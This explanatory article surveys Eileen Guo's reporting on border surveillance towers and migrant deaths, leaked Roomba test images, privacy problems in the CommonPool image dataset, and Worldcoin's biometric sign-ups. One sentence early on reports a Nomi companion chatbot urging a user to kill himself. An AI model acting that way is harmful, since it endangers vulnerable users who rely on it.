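# Eileen Guo's investigations into AI data labor, privacy and chatbot harms

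## Who is Eileen Guo, and how does she investigate AI?

Eileen Guo is a Los Angeles journalist and the senior reporter for features and investigations at MIT Technology Review, a magazine that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology owns. Her investigations of artificial intelligence are mostly about the people who supply its data, the contractors who sort that data, and users who come to harm.

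Before becoming a journalist, Guo worked in international development, including two and a half years in Kabul, where she co-founded a social enterprise for civic technology and citizen journalism. As a freelancer, she then covered what she called the "inequality, injustice, and unintended consequences" beat, including the rosewood trade in Guatemala, childbirth during the coronavirus pandemic and a fatal outbreak in a California prison. She writes on her website that this description "still feels right" and that she now applies it to technology. She says the tech industry shapes the world while "often entrenching existing injustices and inequalities in the process". She takes no position on the site on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

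Guo traced private images from test Roombas, the robot vacuums that iRobot makes, through data annotation work and onto Facebook. Data annotation is the human work of labeling the examples that a machine-learning system learns from, such as by outlining and naming each object in a photograph. These examples, called training data, can be images, text, audio or something else, and many need labels before they are useful. Data annotators are often contractors paid by the task.

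In 2022, Guo examined how Worldcoin, an identity and cryptocurrency project, collected biometric data from its first half a million users. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as iris scans or facial images, that can identify a person. Guo also reported on a companion chatbot from the platform Nomi that urged a user to kill himself. Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or other persona in a continuing relationship with the user.

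### How she gets evidence

Guo's home page asks for tips and gives her username on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Her Roomba story relied on leaked images. When a company works in many countries, she recruits other reporters. For the Worldcoin story, she put together a cross-border team that interviewed more than 35 people in six countries. An Afghan journalist co-reported her story on the biometric databases that fell to the Taliban in 2021. They focused on an Afghan government database funded by foreign donors, while early reports had concentrated on captured American devices for scanning irises, fingerprints and faces.

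She also analyzes documents in bulk. In 2018, during the dispute over family separations at the US border, she scraped 3,457 press releases from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, and built a database to study how the agency presents its work. She later took a similar approach in a data investigation of a Justice Department program against Chinese economic spies.

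Guo says her stories prompted a European Union antitrust investigation of Amazon's plan to buy iRobot, led to suspended contracts and changes in company policy, and informed efforts to write US standards against bias in AI. This is her own account of the effects of her reporting as a whole.

### Matching deaths to towers

"Dying on Camera", which MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published on September 21, 2026, uses these methods on a large scale. Guo wrote the main article with James O'Donnell, the magazine's senior AI reporter. It covers the "virtual wall", the network of surveillance towers that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, operates along the border with Mexico.

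The General Dynamics towers carry ordinary and infrared cameras and can reportedly detect a person up to 7.5 miles away, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit. Newer towers come from Anduril, a defense company founded by Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus headset. An Anduril tower uses radar to detect movement, then points a camera at it. Software classifies what the tower detects as a person, a vehicle or an animal, and alerts agents. CBP calls these towers autonomous because nobody has to watch a screen for the first detection.

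*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) begins with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into southern New Mexico on April 8, 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He walked within range of three towers. Landfill employees spotted him before the Border Patrol did, according to a summary of the article in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). His body lay 360 feet from the closest tower, and he had died of environmental exposure, according to an autopsy.

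To find out how common such deaths were, the reporters needed lists of deaths and towers with places and dates. CBP publishes no comprehensive map of its towers, and outside researchers consistently find its estimates of migrant deaths too low, so the team built both lists itself. The investigation took 15 months and included interviews with more than 45 people. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the methodology article describes the steps.

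The team took more than 1,700 Arizona cases from Humane Borders, a humanitarian group. It took nearly 1,000 more cases from another humanitarian group, No More Deaths, covering California, New Mexico, Yuma County in Arizona, and the Texas counties of El Paso and Hudspeth. No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database* compiles records from medical examiners, coroners, justices of the peace and sheriffs, along with two Border Patrol datasets that the group describes as "very flawed".

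The rest of Texas was the largest gap. The state leaves death investigations to individual counties and has no initiative to share the records online. Beginning in July 2025, the reporters sent records requests to sheriffs in 17 Texas counties. Fourteen supplied usable records, totaling more than 4,000 pages. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300, and some had lost records or kept incomplete ones. The requests yielded more than 1,500 cases, over a third of the eventual total.

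The three groups total roughly 4,200 cases. The team dropped deaths whose records were too vague to map and kept nearly 4,000, going back to 2015. Starting in 2015 let the analysis cover several border policies, presidential administrations and generations of tower.

The list of towers began with a database of about 600 towers that EFF published in April 2026. The reporters checked each tower's coordinates against satellite imagery, then spent months searching older images to find when hundreds of them had first appeared. They needed the dates because a tower that CBP put up in 2023 could not have helped someone who died in 2019.

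Dating the deaths was harder, because months can pass before anyone finds a body in the desert. Greg Hess, director of the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, advised on a framework for using descriptions of the scene, the body and the cause of death to estimate roughly when the person died. With both dates, the team could check whether the remains lay within the advertised range of a tower that was already standing at the time of death. A further analysis of the terrain estimated whether hills blocked the view between them.

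### Results and replies

The reporters counted more than 1,050 deaths between 2015 and early 2026. They write in the main article, as quoted by Matias (2026), that "these deaths are not failures of a few towers". They found deaths within the advertised range of nearly two-thirds of the towers they analyzed. More than 110 of the dead were near autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021.

That last figure is about a tenth of the total, but it can't be used to rank the manufacturers. Anduril's towers have stood for fewer years than many of the others, and a fair comparison would need the number of towers of each kind, how many years each was in service and how many people passed near them. The 110 deaths do show that people kept dying near towers with the newest detection software.

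Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials said the system's algorithms had misclassified groups of people as cattle and its towers had failed to capture crossings. Agents also said they were stretched too thin to answer alerts. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the project's recommendations also lists broken towers. These failures need different remedies. Better training data might help the software tell people from cattle, but it wouldn't free up agents to answer alerts.

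Outside reporting supports parts of this account. Government Technology (2026) describes a leaked internal memo on the towers' inefficiencies, which a government official blamed on outdated equipment and outstanding repairs. Earlier border systems also had trouble with cattle, but they made the opposite mistake. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), a Politico Magazine article, recounts how their software mistakenly sent agents out after grazing cows. Tuning a detector to raise fewer false alarms about animals risks making it miss more people, so the newer mistake may be partly a result of correcting the older one. The published accounts give no error rates that would settle this.

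Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said the autonomous towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. Beckham added that CBP judges the towers by how well they detect, how much they help agents coordinate a response and stay safe, and what the missions achieve. The reporters judged that neither reply substantively addressed their detailed questions. General Dynamics referred them to CBP, and Elbit Systems, which also makes towers, did not respond. The reporters had been asking CBP for interviews and a visit since September 2025. Local officials in Big Bend, Texas, approved a request in July 2026, but Department of Homeland Security headquarters then turned it down.

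### What a death within range can prove

Anduril is right about the logic. A camera's range is the radius of a circle, so a range of 7.5 miles gives an area of about 177 square miles. EFF notes that the real figure may vary with a region's requirements. A lot of the ground inside the circle may also be out of the camera's sight.

The terrain analysis was meant to deal with this, and it helps. In California, Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases over four years in which remains lay within range of a tower. MIT Technology Review estimated that the camera would have had a clear view in more than half of them, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the San Diego article, but that leaves a sizable minority in which it may not have. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) follows Graciela Gómez Hernández, who crossed from Tijuana on September 14, 2025 and was lost within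 a couple of hours. That afternoon she sent her family a last message saying she could not go on. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away. An Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away on the other side of a hill, a difference that a count based on distance alone would miss.

For the border as a whole, the reporters say that most deaths did not occur in the towers' blind spots. This must refer to deaths within range, since 1,050 is only a little over a quarter of the nearly 4,000 cases. Even with a clear line across the terrain, a tower might not have seen a person because of brush, darkness, a camera facing the other way or a broken part. Remains also show only where a journey ended. Someone may have passed in plain view of a tower hours before dying behind a ridge, or walked out of view for hours before dying where a tower could see.

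Even a perfect map of sightlines would not show whether the government saw a person and failed to send anyone, or never saw the person. The reporters call this the most fundamental question in each case and say that records can hardly ever answer it. The Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death, and CBP typically deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. Many bodies lie undiscovered for longer than that. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) points to an exception in a government privacy document on the autonomous towers, which indicates a possible 30-day limit for imagery but also provides for keeping "learning training data" and states that "these records should not be deleted". On that reading, CBP may keep an image indefinitely to improve the software after deleting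 the footage that could explain a death.

A larger difficulty is that towers stand where people cross, and busy routes will have more deaths near them whether or not the equipment works. Suppose a tower led agents to 99 of every 100 people who passed. Some of those it missed would still die, and on the map that tower would look the same as one that had never worked. Measuring performance would require knowing how many people the towers helped agents reach. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that CBP's data on when surveillance technology led to an apprehension were inaccurate and unreliable. Agents told the reporters that recording this remains a low priority. The number of people who crossed unnoticed is also unknown.

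Surveillance in southern Arizona also forced migrants onto more dangerous desert routes, according to a 2019 study by researchers at the University of Arizona and Earlham College that Coda Story describes. The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants* likewise cites research on the location of remains to argue that towers push people into remote country beyond the zones of detection. If so, some of the deaths attributable to the virtual wall happened beyond the towers' range. Both findings can be true, since nearly three-quarters of cases fall outside the range count, but whether towers change people's routes is a separate question from whether they detect people who walk past.

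Some of the errors lower the count and so work against the reporters' case. Government records suggest that CBP has about 800 towers, so the analysis missed roughly 200, and any deaths near only those towers were not counted. Three of the Texas counties supplied no usable data, and no database includes people whose bodies have not been found. The figure of 1,050 is therefore probably too low as a count of deaths within range, though it is too high as a count of proven missed detections. A *Media Monitor* item on a later panel discussion blurs this distinction by describing people who moved through areas "watched by these towers", when the data show only that the deaths were within range.

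The project's best-supported criticism, which doesn't depend on the towers' range, comes from sources who told the reporters that CBP has never audited deaths near its towers, although it has had the means since at least 2015. They also said that no rule requires CBP to check a death against its tower records. Such a check would take little work in a case like that of Morales, who died 360 feet from a tower. The reporters recommend making it routine, along with a full audit, better records of deaths and proper tracking of when the technology leads to an apprehension. CBP has the alerts and maintenance logs, so it could test Anduril's reply in a way that outside journalists cannot.

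O'Donnell and Guo report that CBP plans to spend $1 billion on nearly 1,500 more border surveillance towers by 2034, and Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026) also describes a plan to triple the total. A June 2026 GAO report gives similar numbers, with 803 towers in the field and an eventual 2,300, but it puts the cost of the next 175 alone at $1.4 billion. The law now requires all the new towers to have AI. In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the department-level office that oversaw its major spending programs.

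## How did private images from test Roombas end up on Facebook?

In 2020, data annotators in Venezuela who were labeling images for a Roomba project posted screenshots of them in closed groups on Facebook and on Discord, a chat platform. Guo later obtained 15 of the screenshots. She published her first article about them in December 2022 and a follow-up, about people who had tested iRobot's machines, in January 2023.

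### From a bathroom to a Facebook group

The best-known screenshots, which show a young woman sitting on a toilet, came from a development version of the Roomba J7, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022). iRobot designed the J series to recognize and steer around obstacles such as shoes and socks, which requires a front-facing camera and a lot of training data. To collect that data, the company modified the hardware and software of some robots and placed them in the homes of employees and test users. Test users run preproduction devices at home and let the maker collect data from them.

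Guo explained in a Marketplace radio interview, *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023), that the robot sent its images to iRobot's servers and iRobot passed them to outside companies for annotation. One was Scale AI, a San Francisco startup that hires contractors around the world. iRobot shared more than 2 million images with Scale, according to an IBM blog post, so the 15 screenshots are a tiny part of what annotators could have seen.

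In the 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labeled objects in pictures of home interiors. Some of the pictures showed people's faces. Guo says the annotators posted the screenshots to get help identifying strange shapes in homes set up very differently from those in Venezuela, not to violate anyone's privacy. Someone then leaked the screenshots to MIT Technology Review, and iRobot confirmed that its development robots had taken all 15 images.

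Most of the images are less intimate than the bathroom series. They show rooms in homes around the world, some with people in them and one with a dog. In another, a boy of about 8 or 9 looks at the robot with what Guo described to Marketplace as absolute curiosity. The annotators saw his face, which the magazine hid before publishing the picture.

The screenshot of the woman had a note telling annotators not to tag it because it was "only here for your context". Guo took this as a sign that iRobot saw nothing wrong with showing faces to contractors. The note may also have been a standard label for neighboring video frames. If so, it's possible that nobody checked this frame before sending it out. Either way, annotators saw a woman on a toilet in an image they didn't need to label.

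Scale AI said that sharing the screenshots broke its contractors' agreements, according to HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet*. The rule was probably hard to follow, because the quickest and easiest way for annotators to identify an unfamiliar object is to send a screenshot to another annotator. Guo concluded that the system could not be secure while it depended on gig workers whom iRobot did not control. Her interviews with annotators and with researchers who study them suggested that other sensitive images had probably leaked too.

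Venezuela's economic collapse helps explain why so many people there label data. *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe*, an MIT Technology Review article by reporters other than Guo, describes Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who signed up with the labeling platform Appen to earn extra money while studying for a well-paid career in the oil industry. When inflation soared and stable jobs disappeared, labeling became her full-time work.

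### What the test users signed

iRobot's main defense was consent. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, wrote on LinkedIn that the images came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed agreements, and that no customer's data was involved. The company added that its development robots carried a visible sticker warning that they were recording video. It said retail J-series robots immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. Angle also argued that iRobot had to make such images available in order to train its object recognition.

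Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 then contacted Guo to dispute this account. Her follow-up in MIT Technology Review, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), describes their complaints. They said they had not given informed consent, which requires understanding what a company will collect, who will see it and what may go wrong. Most did not object to the recording itself. Guo had found a similar problem at Worldcoin, where people signed up without fully understanding what they were agreeing to.

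iRobot found some of its testers through Betabound, a website where companies recruit volunteers to try products. The testers told Guo that they ran the vacuum several times a week for several weeks, received gift cards worth $30 to $120, and had to return the robot. One of them, whom she calls B, got $30 for three months of daily collection. These sums make "paid data collectors" a generous description of the people she interviewed, though iRobot said that it had recruited other collectors elsewhere and that pay varied with the work.

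The central document is a roughly 1,300-word "global test agreement for development robots". Half a dozen people independently gave Guo similar versions, which they had signed between 2019 and 2022. Testers had to acknowledge that iRobot might use their text, video, images or audio for many purposes, including "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". In return, iRobot promised to vet its outside vendors for privacy and security and to bind them to strict confidentiality.

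A careful reader could have inferred from this that iRobot would train software on the images and that other companies might process them. But none of the agreements Guo saw mentioned that people would look at the images. In the agreement, iRobot told testers living outside the United States that it might process their data in countries with weaker protections. There was no equivalent passage for Americans, and several of them told Guo they were surprised that their data had gone abroad.

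How much testers understood depended largely on what they already knew about machine learning. Greg, a software engineer who estimates that he has tested more than 50 products, expected software to do most of the work and people to review the exceptions. Another tester assumed that iRobot would look at the recordings only to investigate a problem. One had skimmed the terms and missed the part about third parties.

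Igor, who works in IT for a bank, disagreed with the others about disclosure. He had understood that the robot would record video in his home and that iRobot would have it tagged, and he thought the company had disclosed this responsibly, though he pointed out that he was "not an average internet user". But he did not think the agreement excused storage and controls that "allowed a contractor to export the data".

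Igor's distinction is useful because better wording would not have stopped the leak. If iRobot had clearly told every tester that contractors in Venezuela would see images of their bathrooms, some testers would have refused and others might have closed the bathroom door, but an annotator could still have taken a screenshot of any image that was collected.

### What the agreements settle

People signed agreements that allowed iRobot to use their images for machine learning, which supports part of the company's defense. Nothing in Guo's reporting contradicts the statement that the images came from test robots, not customers' vacuums. She told Marketplace that she began the investigation worried about customer data and ended up a little relieved.

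The general form does not mention the people who do the annotating, so it could not by itself have produced informed consent to annotation. James Baussmann, iRobot's spokesperson, said that the general wording covered many kinds of test and that tests collecting images for annotation had their own specific terms. He added that iRobot could not be sure that Guo's interviewees had taken part in the work that produced the leaked images.

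That answer could be correct. The people in the 15 images may have signed clearer terms than the ones Guo saw, and her interviewees may have been in different tests. But iRobot, citing legal reasons, had refused to show her the agreements for those images, which were the only documents that could confirm its defense. The company could have released a blank copy of the annotation terms without identifying anyone.

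Greg believes iRobot broke its promise about vendors, but the leak alone doesn't prove this. iRobot promised to bind vendors to confidentiality, and if Scale's account of its contractors' agreements is accurate, a chain of confidentiality rules existed on paper. It remains unclear whether iRobot vetted Scale properly, because neither company has published the records needed to judge that.

No version of the form could have solved the problem of other people in the house. According to iRobot, the agreement encouraged participants to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, "including children". Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected that this leaves one person to consent for everyone in the home. In Malwarebytes' podcast *A private moment, caught by a Roomba, ended up on Facebook* (2023), Guo concluded that "we just don't know what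 it is that we're consenting to". That describes the testers better than the boy in the leaked picture, who had presumably signed nothing and had no say.

### The companies and the workers since then

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after Guo asked about the images in the fall of 2022. It said it was taking steps to prevent another leak, but it did not answer her questions about what they were. It also said it had notified the people who appeared in the 15 images. The testers who contacted MIT Technology Review had received no notice, and iRobot did not respond when the magazine asked whether it would inform other participants.

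Amazon had agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, but the companies abandoned the deal in January 2024 because they saw no path to approval in the European Union. The European Commission's formal objections concerned Amazon's power to disadvantage rival vacuums in its online store, so the leak was at most a minor factor. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan to transfer ownership to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer. Scale AI fared much better, with Meta investing $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in June 2025 and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

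Gains for annotators are harder to find. The US Department of Labor investigated whether Scale was complying with federal wage law, then dropped the inquiry in May 2025. A finding against the company would have done little for annotators in Venezuela, because the law covers work done in the United States.

Demand for recordings of home life has continued. In April 2026, the journalist Michelle Kim reported on workers who film their own chores to train robots. Unlike the Roomba testers, such workers control the camera and can keep it out of the bathroom. Other people in the home still have little control over being recorded, and a worker who agrees to film may still not know who will watch the video.

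### Scraped data, where nobody signed anything

iRobot could at least point to signatures. Much training data comes from people who never volunteered for a test, including chatbot users whose conversations companies keep and people whose pictures are somewhere on the web. In July 2025, Guo reported on other researchers' audit of one large collection of web pictures, DataComp CommonPool. The audit itself is Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

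CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators used snapshots from 2014 to 2022 in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. They extracted each image's address and descriptive text, downloaded the images, filtered them and removed duplicates. They released only a table of addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the images runs a script that fetches each one from its original site.

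The researchers were looking for personally identifiable information, data that can be tied to a particular person, such as a passport image or a résumé. The full set of 12.8 billion images was too large to inspect by hand, so they downloaded the curators' "small" version, a random 0.1 percent, or 12.8 million samples. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, Social Security numbers, passports and children's birth certificates.

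For résumés, the researchers made an estimate for the whole dataset. Software read the text in every image and picked out those containing terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" or "cover letter", excluding any with obvious filler text. This gave 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers reviewed these and kept 805 that showed a legible résumé or cover letter and did not clearly belong to an invented person. They then searched for each person online and counted the 168 documents for which a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page had the same name and at least three matching details, such as job title, city or graduation year.

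The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so finding 168 documents in it gives an estimated total of about 168,000. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different number. For a count of rare items, the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, or about 13 here. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 25, each way, so it runs from roughly 142 to 194. Multiplying by a thousand gives the published range of 142,000 to 194,000, and "at least 142,000" is its lower end.

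In a later version of the paper, Hong and colleagues give the range as 136,000 to 200,000, using the same 168 documents. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval when a study reports several, to reduce the chance that any of them is wrong. The lower figure is therefore the better one to quote now, although the difference hardly affects the argument.

Both figures count images, and the number of people is probably smaller, because 20 of the 168 résumés appeared in duplicate across image-hosting sites. The overall count of résumé images is likely to be an underestimate, because the search missed résumés without the chosen keywords and those of people with no public profile, and about a fifth of all the image links in the sample no longer worked.

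Many of the 168 documents contained more than a work history. In all, 112 gave a physical address, and 11 of those were explicitly home addresses. Some documents listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

### Why the filters missed so much

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by filtering out sexual and toxic material and running a face detector so that the download script would blur faces by default. Neither step was designed to catch résumés, which aren't sexual or toxic and still show a name, phone number and address after the photograph is blurred. The curators did not use software to remove email addresses or identity numbers.

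The blurring also missed many faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images, and it flagged faces in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and found real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, the curators' tool would have missed faces in about 109 million images across the full dataset, and the researchers put the range at 100 million to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognize from the face alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a young child.

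Even a perfect face detector would have left other problems. Anyone who downloads the dataset can turn off the blurring, and the table lists the position of every detected face, which makes faces easier to extract. Captions may name the person pictured, and some files contain the exact coordinates where the photograph was taken.

Better software would have helped, but the researchers' experience suggests it would not have been enough. They used a Microsoft tool that searches text for personal details, and it flagged random strings of digits as account numbers while missing details that fit no standard pattern. They checked the results by hand to weed out false alarms, which is feasible for a few thousand images but not for billions. Even a filter that failed on only one image in a thousand would let through 12.8 million in a set of 12.8 billion.

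CommonPool's curators trained models on the dataset with and without blurred faces, and the models performed about equally well. This result is relevant to Angle's claim that training required visible images, but it may not apply to a vacuum that has to recognize people on the floor, because the curators' models match images to text. Still, it suggests that iRobot should have tested whether its annotators needed to see faces before assuming that they did.

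The curators' best defense is that the material was already public, and that they warned that the dataset very likely contained sensitive data and said they intended it for academic research. Some people also post résumés so that strangers will read them. Yet the license for the table allows commercial use, and most of the résumé images the researchers could date went online before 2022, and few people then could have expected an image generator to learn from them. Hong and colleagues also traced a Social Security number that someone appeared to have posted on their own social media account. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would have made no difference.

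The law is less settled than either side suggests. European data protection law covers personal data even when it is publicly accessible. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but only if a company has a reasonable basis for believing that the person made it public. The researchers argue that an automated scraper can never have such a basis, because it can't tell a deliberate posting from a leak. This is a reasonable reading of the statutes, but it is not a court ruling.

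In one practical respect, people in scraped data are worse off than the Roomba testers. iRobot could identify the people in the 15 images, notify them and cancel a contract. CommonPool's curators don't know who is in their dataset, and users had downloaded it and its smaller versions more than 2 million times by the time of the audit. Hugging Face, which hosts the table, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but people have to suspect their data is there before they would think to use it. Removing an entry also doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded or models they have trained.

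## How did Worldcoin recruit its first half a million users?

Contractors recruited Worldcoin's first users in person, whereas nobody asked the people in CommonPool for anything. The contractors pointed a silver sphere at users' eyes and offered them money or tokens. Guo investigated these sign-ups with the journalist Adi Renaldi, and MIT Technology Review published their article in April 2022, more than a year before the currency launched.

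### What the Orb collects

Tools for Humanity, the San Francisco company that develops Worldcoin, announced the project in October 2021. Its founders include Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, and Alex Blania, its chief executive. They planned to give everyone on Earth a free share of a new cryptocurrency and to reach a billion users by 2023. Altman also spoke of his interest in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Fortune (2021) reported that each person's coins could be worth between $10 and $200, and that the earliest users would get the most, which gave people a reason to join quickly.

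Worldcoin needed to stop people from claiming its free handout more than once. In a launch statement quoted by Tech Policy Press, the company described its main challenge as proving "unique-humanness" without intruding on privacy. Email addresses wouldn't work because one person can open many of them, and a passport check would reveal each person's identity. Irises differ from person to person, so the company built a device called the Orb to scan them.

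The Orb photographs a person's irises while other sensors check that a live person is present. Software converts the iris image into a code, which according to Gizmodo is a binary number with 12,800 digits, and the system compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person can open a digital wallet. Two photographs of the same eye are never quite identical, so the software has to look for similar codes rather than identical ones. Matching too loosely turns away newcomers whose codes resemble someone else's, while matching too strictly lets people enroll twice.

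An enrolled person can later prove to a website that they are on the list without revealing which entry is theirs. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, which relies mostly on the company's own documentation, describes a design that stops the company from linking transactions to an iris record.

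Fortune (2023) found it plausible that nobody could turn the code back into a picture of the eye. But the code can still be used to recognize the same eye, which is its purpose. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, objected in 2021 that deleting a scan means little if the company keeps a code that will match future scans.

Worldcoin also kept the pictures it took of users during the field tests. Its consent form covered high-resolution images of their bodies, faces, eyes and irises, which the company used to train software that recognizes irises and detects fraud. It promised to delete the images once the software was good enough, but gave no date. The form also mentioned a radar for detecting heartbeat and breathing, which the company told the reporters it had never used.

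### A giveaway in Gunungguruh

Guo and Renaldi begin with Iyus Ruswandi, a 35-year-old furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh. One morning in December 2021 his mother woke him early because a technology company was holding a "social assistance giveaway" at the local Islamic elementary school. Some people had been queuing since six. Village officials handed out numbered tickets while Worldcoin's representatives collected email addresses and phone numbers and scanned faces and irises.

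Ruswandi, who had lost much of his work in the pandemic, traded cryptocurrency in his spare time, so he was better prepared than most of his neighbors. He asked which charity this was but didn't find out. Many villagers used the internet only through the Facebook app that came with their phones, and the representatives first had to set up email accounts for them. Ruswandi wondered why a new cryptocurrency would start with people like them instead of enthusiasts.

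By March 2022, Worldcoin had scanned about 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing. The company said it had chosen a sample that represented the world, and the country count doesn't refute this, since most people live in developing countries. The way its representatives approached people is a more serious problem than the choice of countries.

In Sudan, operators found it hard to explain digital money to people who had no email address, so they held a contest with AirPods as the prize, which drew about 20,000 sign-ups. At an Islamic high school in West Java, Worldcoin had proposed a workshop on cryptocurrency. A member of the reporting team watched the 45-minute session, where staff were too busy enrolling more than a dozen students to teach them the subject or explain how to withdraw consent. At least one participant was 15, too young to sign up under Worldcoin's own terms.

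The rewards were often worth less than they seemed. Worldcoin promised new users about $20 in its currency, and later 25 tokens, but the currency did not yet exist. Some could choose bitcoin instead until the company ended the option of cashing out in the fall of 2021. After that, users had only a promise of future tokens. Many interviewees suspected a scam but signed up anyway in case it wasn't, and some only wanted lunch money.

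The evidence for payments to officials comes from West Java, where Worldcoin held sign-ups in about 20 villages. The head of the Gunungguruh school said a local official coordinating the events paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each successful scan. He estimated that 170 people took part, which would make the total about $24. The official's superior called it money for coffee and cigarettes, a euphemism for tipping officials. The money came from a company co-founded by Worldcoin's top-performing operator, who said he paid people to help gather the public. According to the article, Indonesian law forbids such tips with very few exceptions.

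Worldcoin said it had not known about the payments, called them isolated and suggested they were probably genuine costs such as permits. The people involved gave the reporters a different account. The sums were tiny, but many villagers thought the government was running the event, and nobody told them that some of the officials present were being paid to promote it.

### Consent and extra data

Worldcoin said that it fully informed every field-test user about what data it would collect and how it would use that data. None of the people Guo and Renaldi interviewed remembered being told this. No one had clearly told them that they were test users, that the company would train its software on their images, or that they could ask for deletion. Ángel Rodriguez, a subway guard in Santiago, Chile, ticked a box to accept terms written in English, a language he doesn't understand. The app and its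 link to the consent form appeared only in late 2021, at least a year after testing began.

The consent form was weak even for users who could read it. By consenting, they accepted that the company's policies might not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told the reporters that the law allows no such exception. Worldcoin replied that it complied fully and had removed the caveats, but they were still online when the article appeared.

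The company also said that it never required an email address or phone number, but almost everyone interviewed had needed an email address to log in, and some had given a phone number. Several students in Nairobi said that operators had photographed their identity cards. Worldcoin denied asking users for identity documents and said that contact details were optional, though people who withheld them could not send or receive tokens. These few cases can't show how often operators took extra data, but they show that the company's description of its software did not reliably match what happened when people signed up at the Orb.

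### The operators

Worldcoin hired orb operators, local contractors who signed people up and scanned their irises, and many of them hired others. Bryan Mtembei, a recent engineering graduate in Nakuru, Kenya, wanted some basic training, but WeeTracker's *DISRUPTION OR DYSTOPIA?* quotes his instructions as "bring more people in to get yourself more money". About 40 percent of the people he approached worried about giving up their biometric data, and he answered their questions as best he could. He earned 50 shillings (44 cents) for each of the 150 to 200 people he enrolled, or $66 to $88 in total.

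BuzzFeed News published a separate investigation in the same month, based on confidential presentations, contracts, more than 100 screenshots of operators' discussions and interviews with eight current and former operators. It described how Worldcoin used pay and quotas to pressure operators. They normally earned $3 per sign-up, and $6 for each one beyond their target. Those who enrolled fewer than 500 people a week for two weeks in a row had to give up their Orb, and those who enrolled more than 700 could get a second. If the same rate applied in Kenya, whoever hired Mtembei kept about $2.56 of every $3.

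Both investigations found consent forms in English, faulty Orbs, stored images with no deletion date, and people who had signed up for money they could not spend. Guo and Renaldi relied mostly on people who had been scanned by the Orb or had operated it, while BuzzFeed News used internal documents as well as operators. Only Guo and Renaldi reported the gifts in Sudan and the payments to officials. BuzzFeed News added that police in Zimbabwe detained at least two distributors. Blania acknowledged fewer than five such incidents.

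Together, the two articles also undermine one of Worldcoin's main defenses. When BuzzFeed News asked about the English forms, the company said operators were there to explain them in local languages. But operators like Mtembei could not have explained what the company had never told them, and they lost money whenever an honest explanation discouraged someone from signing up.

Worldcoin told MIT Technology Review that it was moving away from paying by the number of sign-ups. In March 2022 it began paying operators in some countries $5.30 for each new user who came back to claim tokens at least three times, and 60 cents for each one who didn't. Operators would earn less than the old $3 per sign-up unless slightly more than half of their recruits came back that often, and some planned a strike. The new scheme rewarded operators for finding people who wanted the currency, but not for explaining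 the scans.

The Orbs also did not reliably prevent repeat sign-ups, which was their main purpose. Two operators told BuzzFeed News that they could enroll the same person more than once, and one had repeatedly scanned about 20 friends in a night. Blania confirmed that repeat sign-ups had happened and blamed early prototypes for some of the trouble. According to Guo and Renaldi, a businessman in Indonesia got into the wallets of more than 200 people who had already passed their scans, and he moved their bitcoin out. No iris check at enrollment could have prevented that, because it doesn't verify who controls the account later.

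### The company's answer and the case for the project

Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* quotes Blania's general answer that the reporters had "looked at the testing operation of a Series A company", meaning one at an early stage of funding. The company called nearly every problem isolated and said that people would soon be able to join without sharing biometric data with it. Field tests do reveal faults, and the heat in Kenya affected the Orb in ways its makers had not seen in Germany. But the company could have afforded to translate a consent form before scanning 450,000 people, since investors had recently put in $100 million at a valuation of $3 billion.

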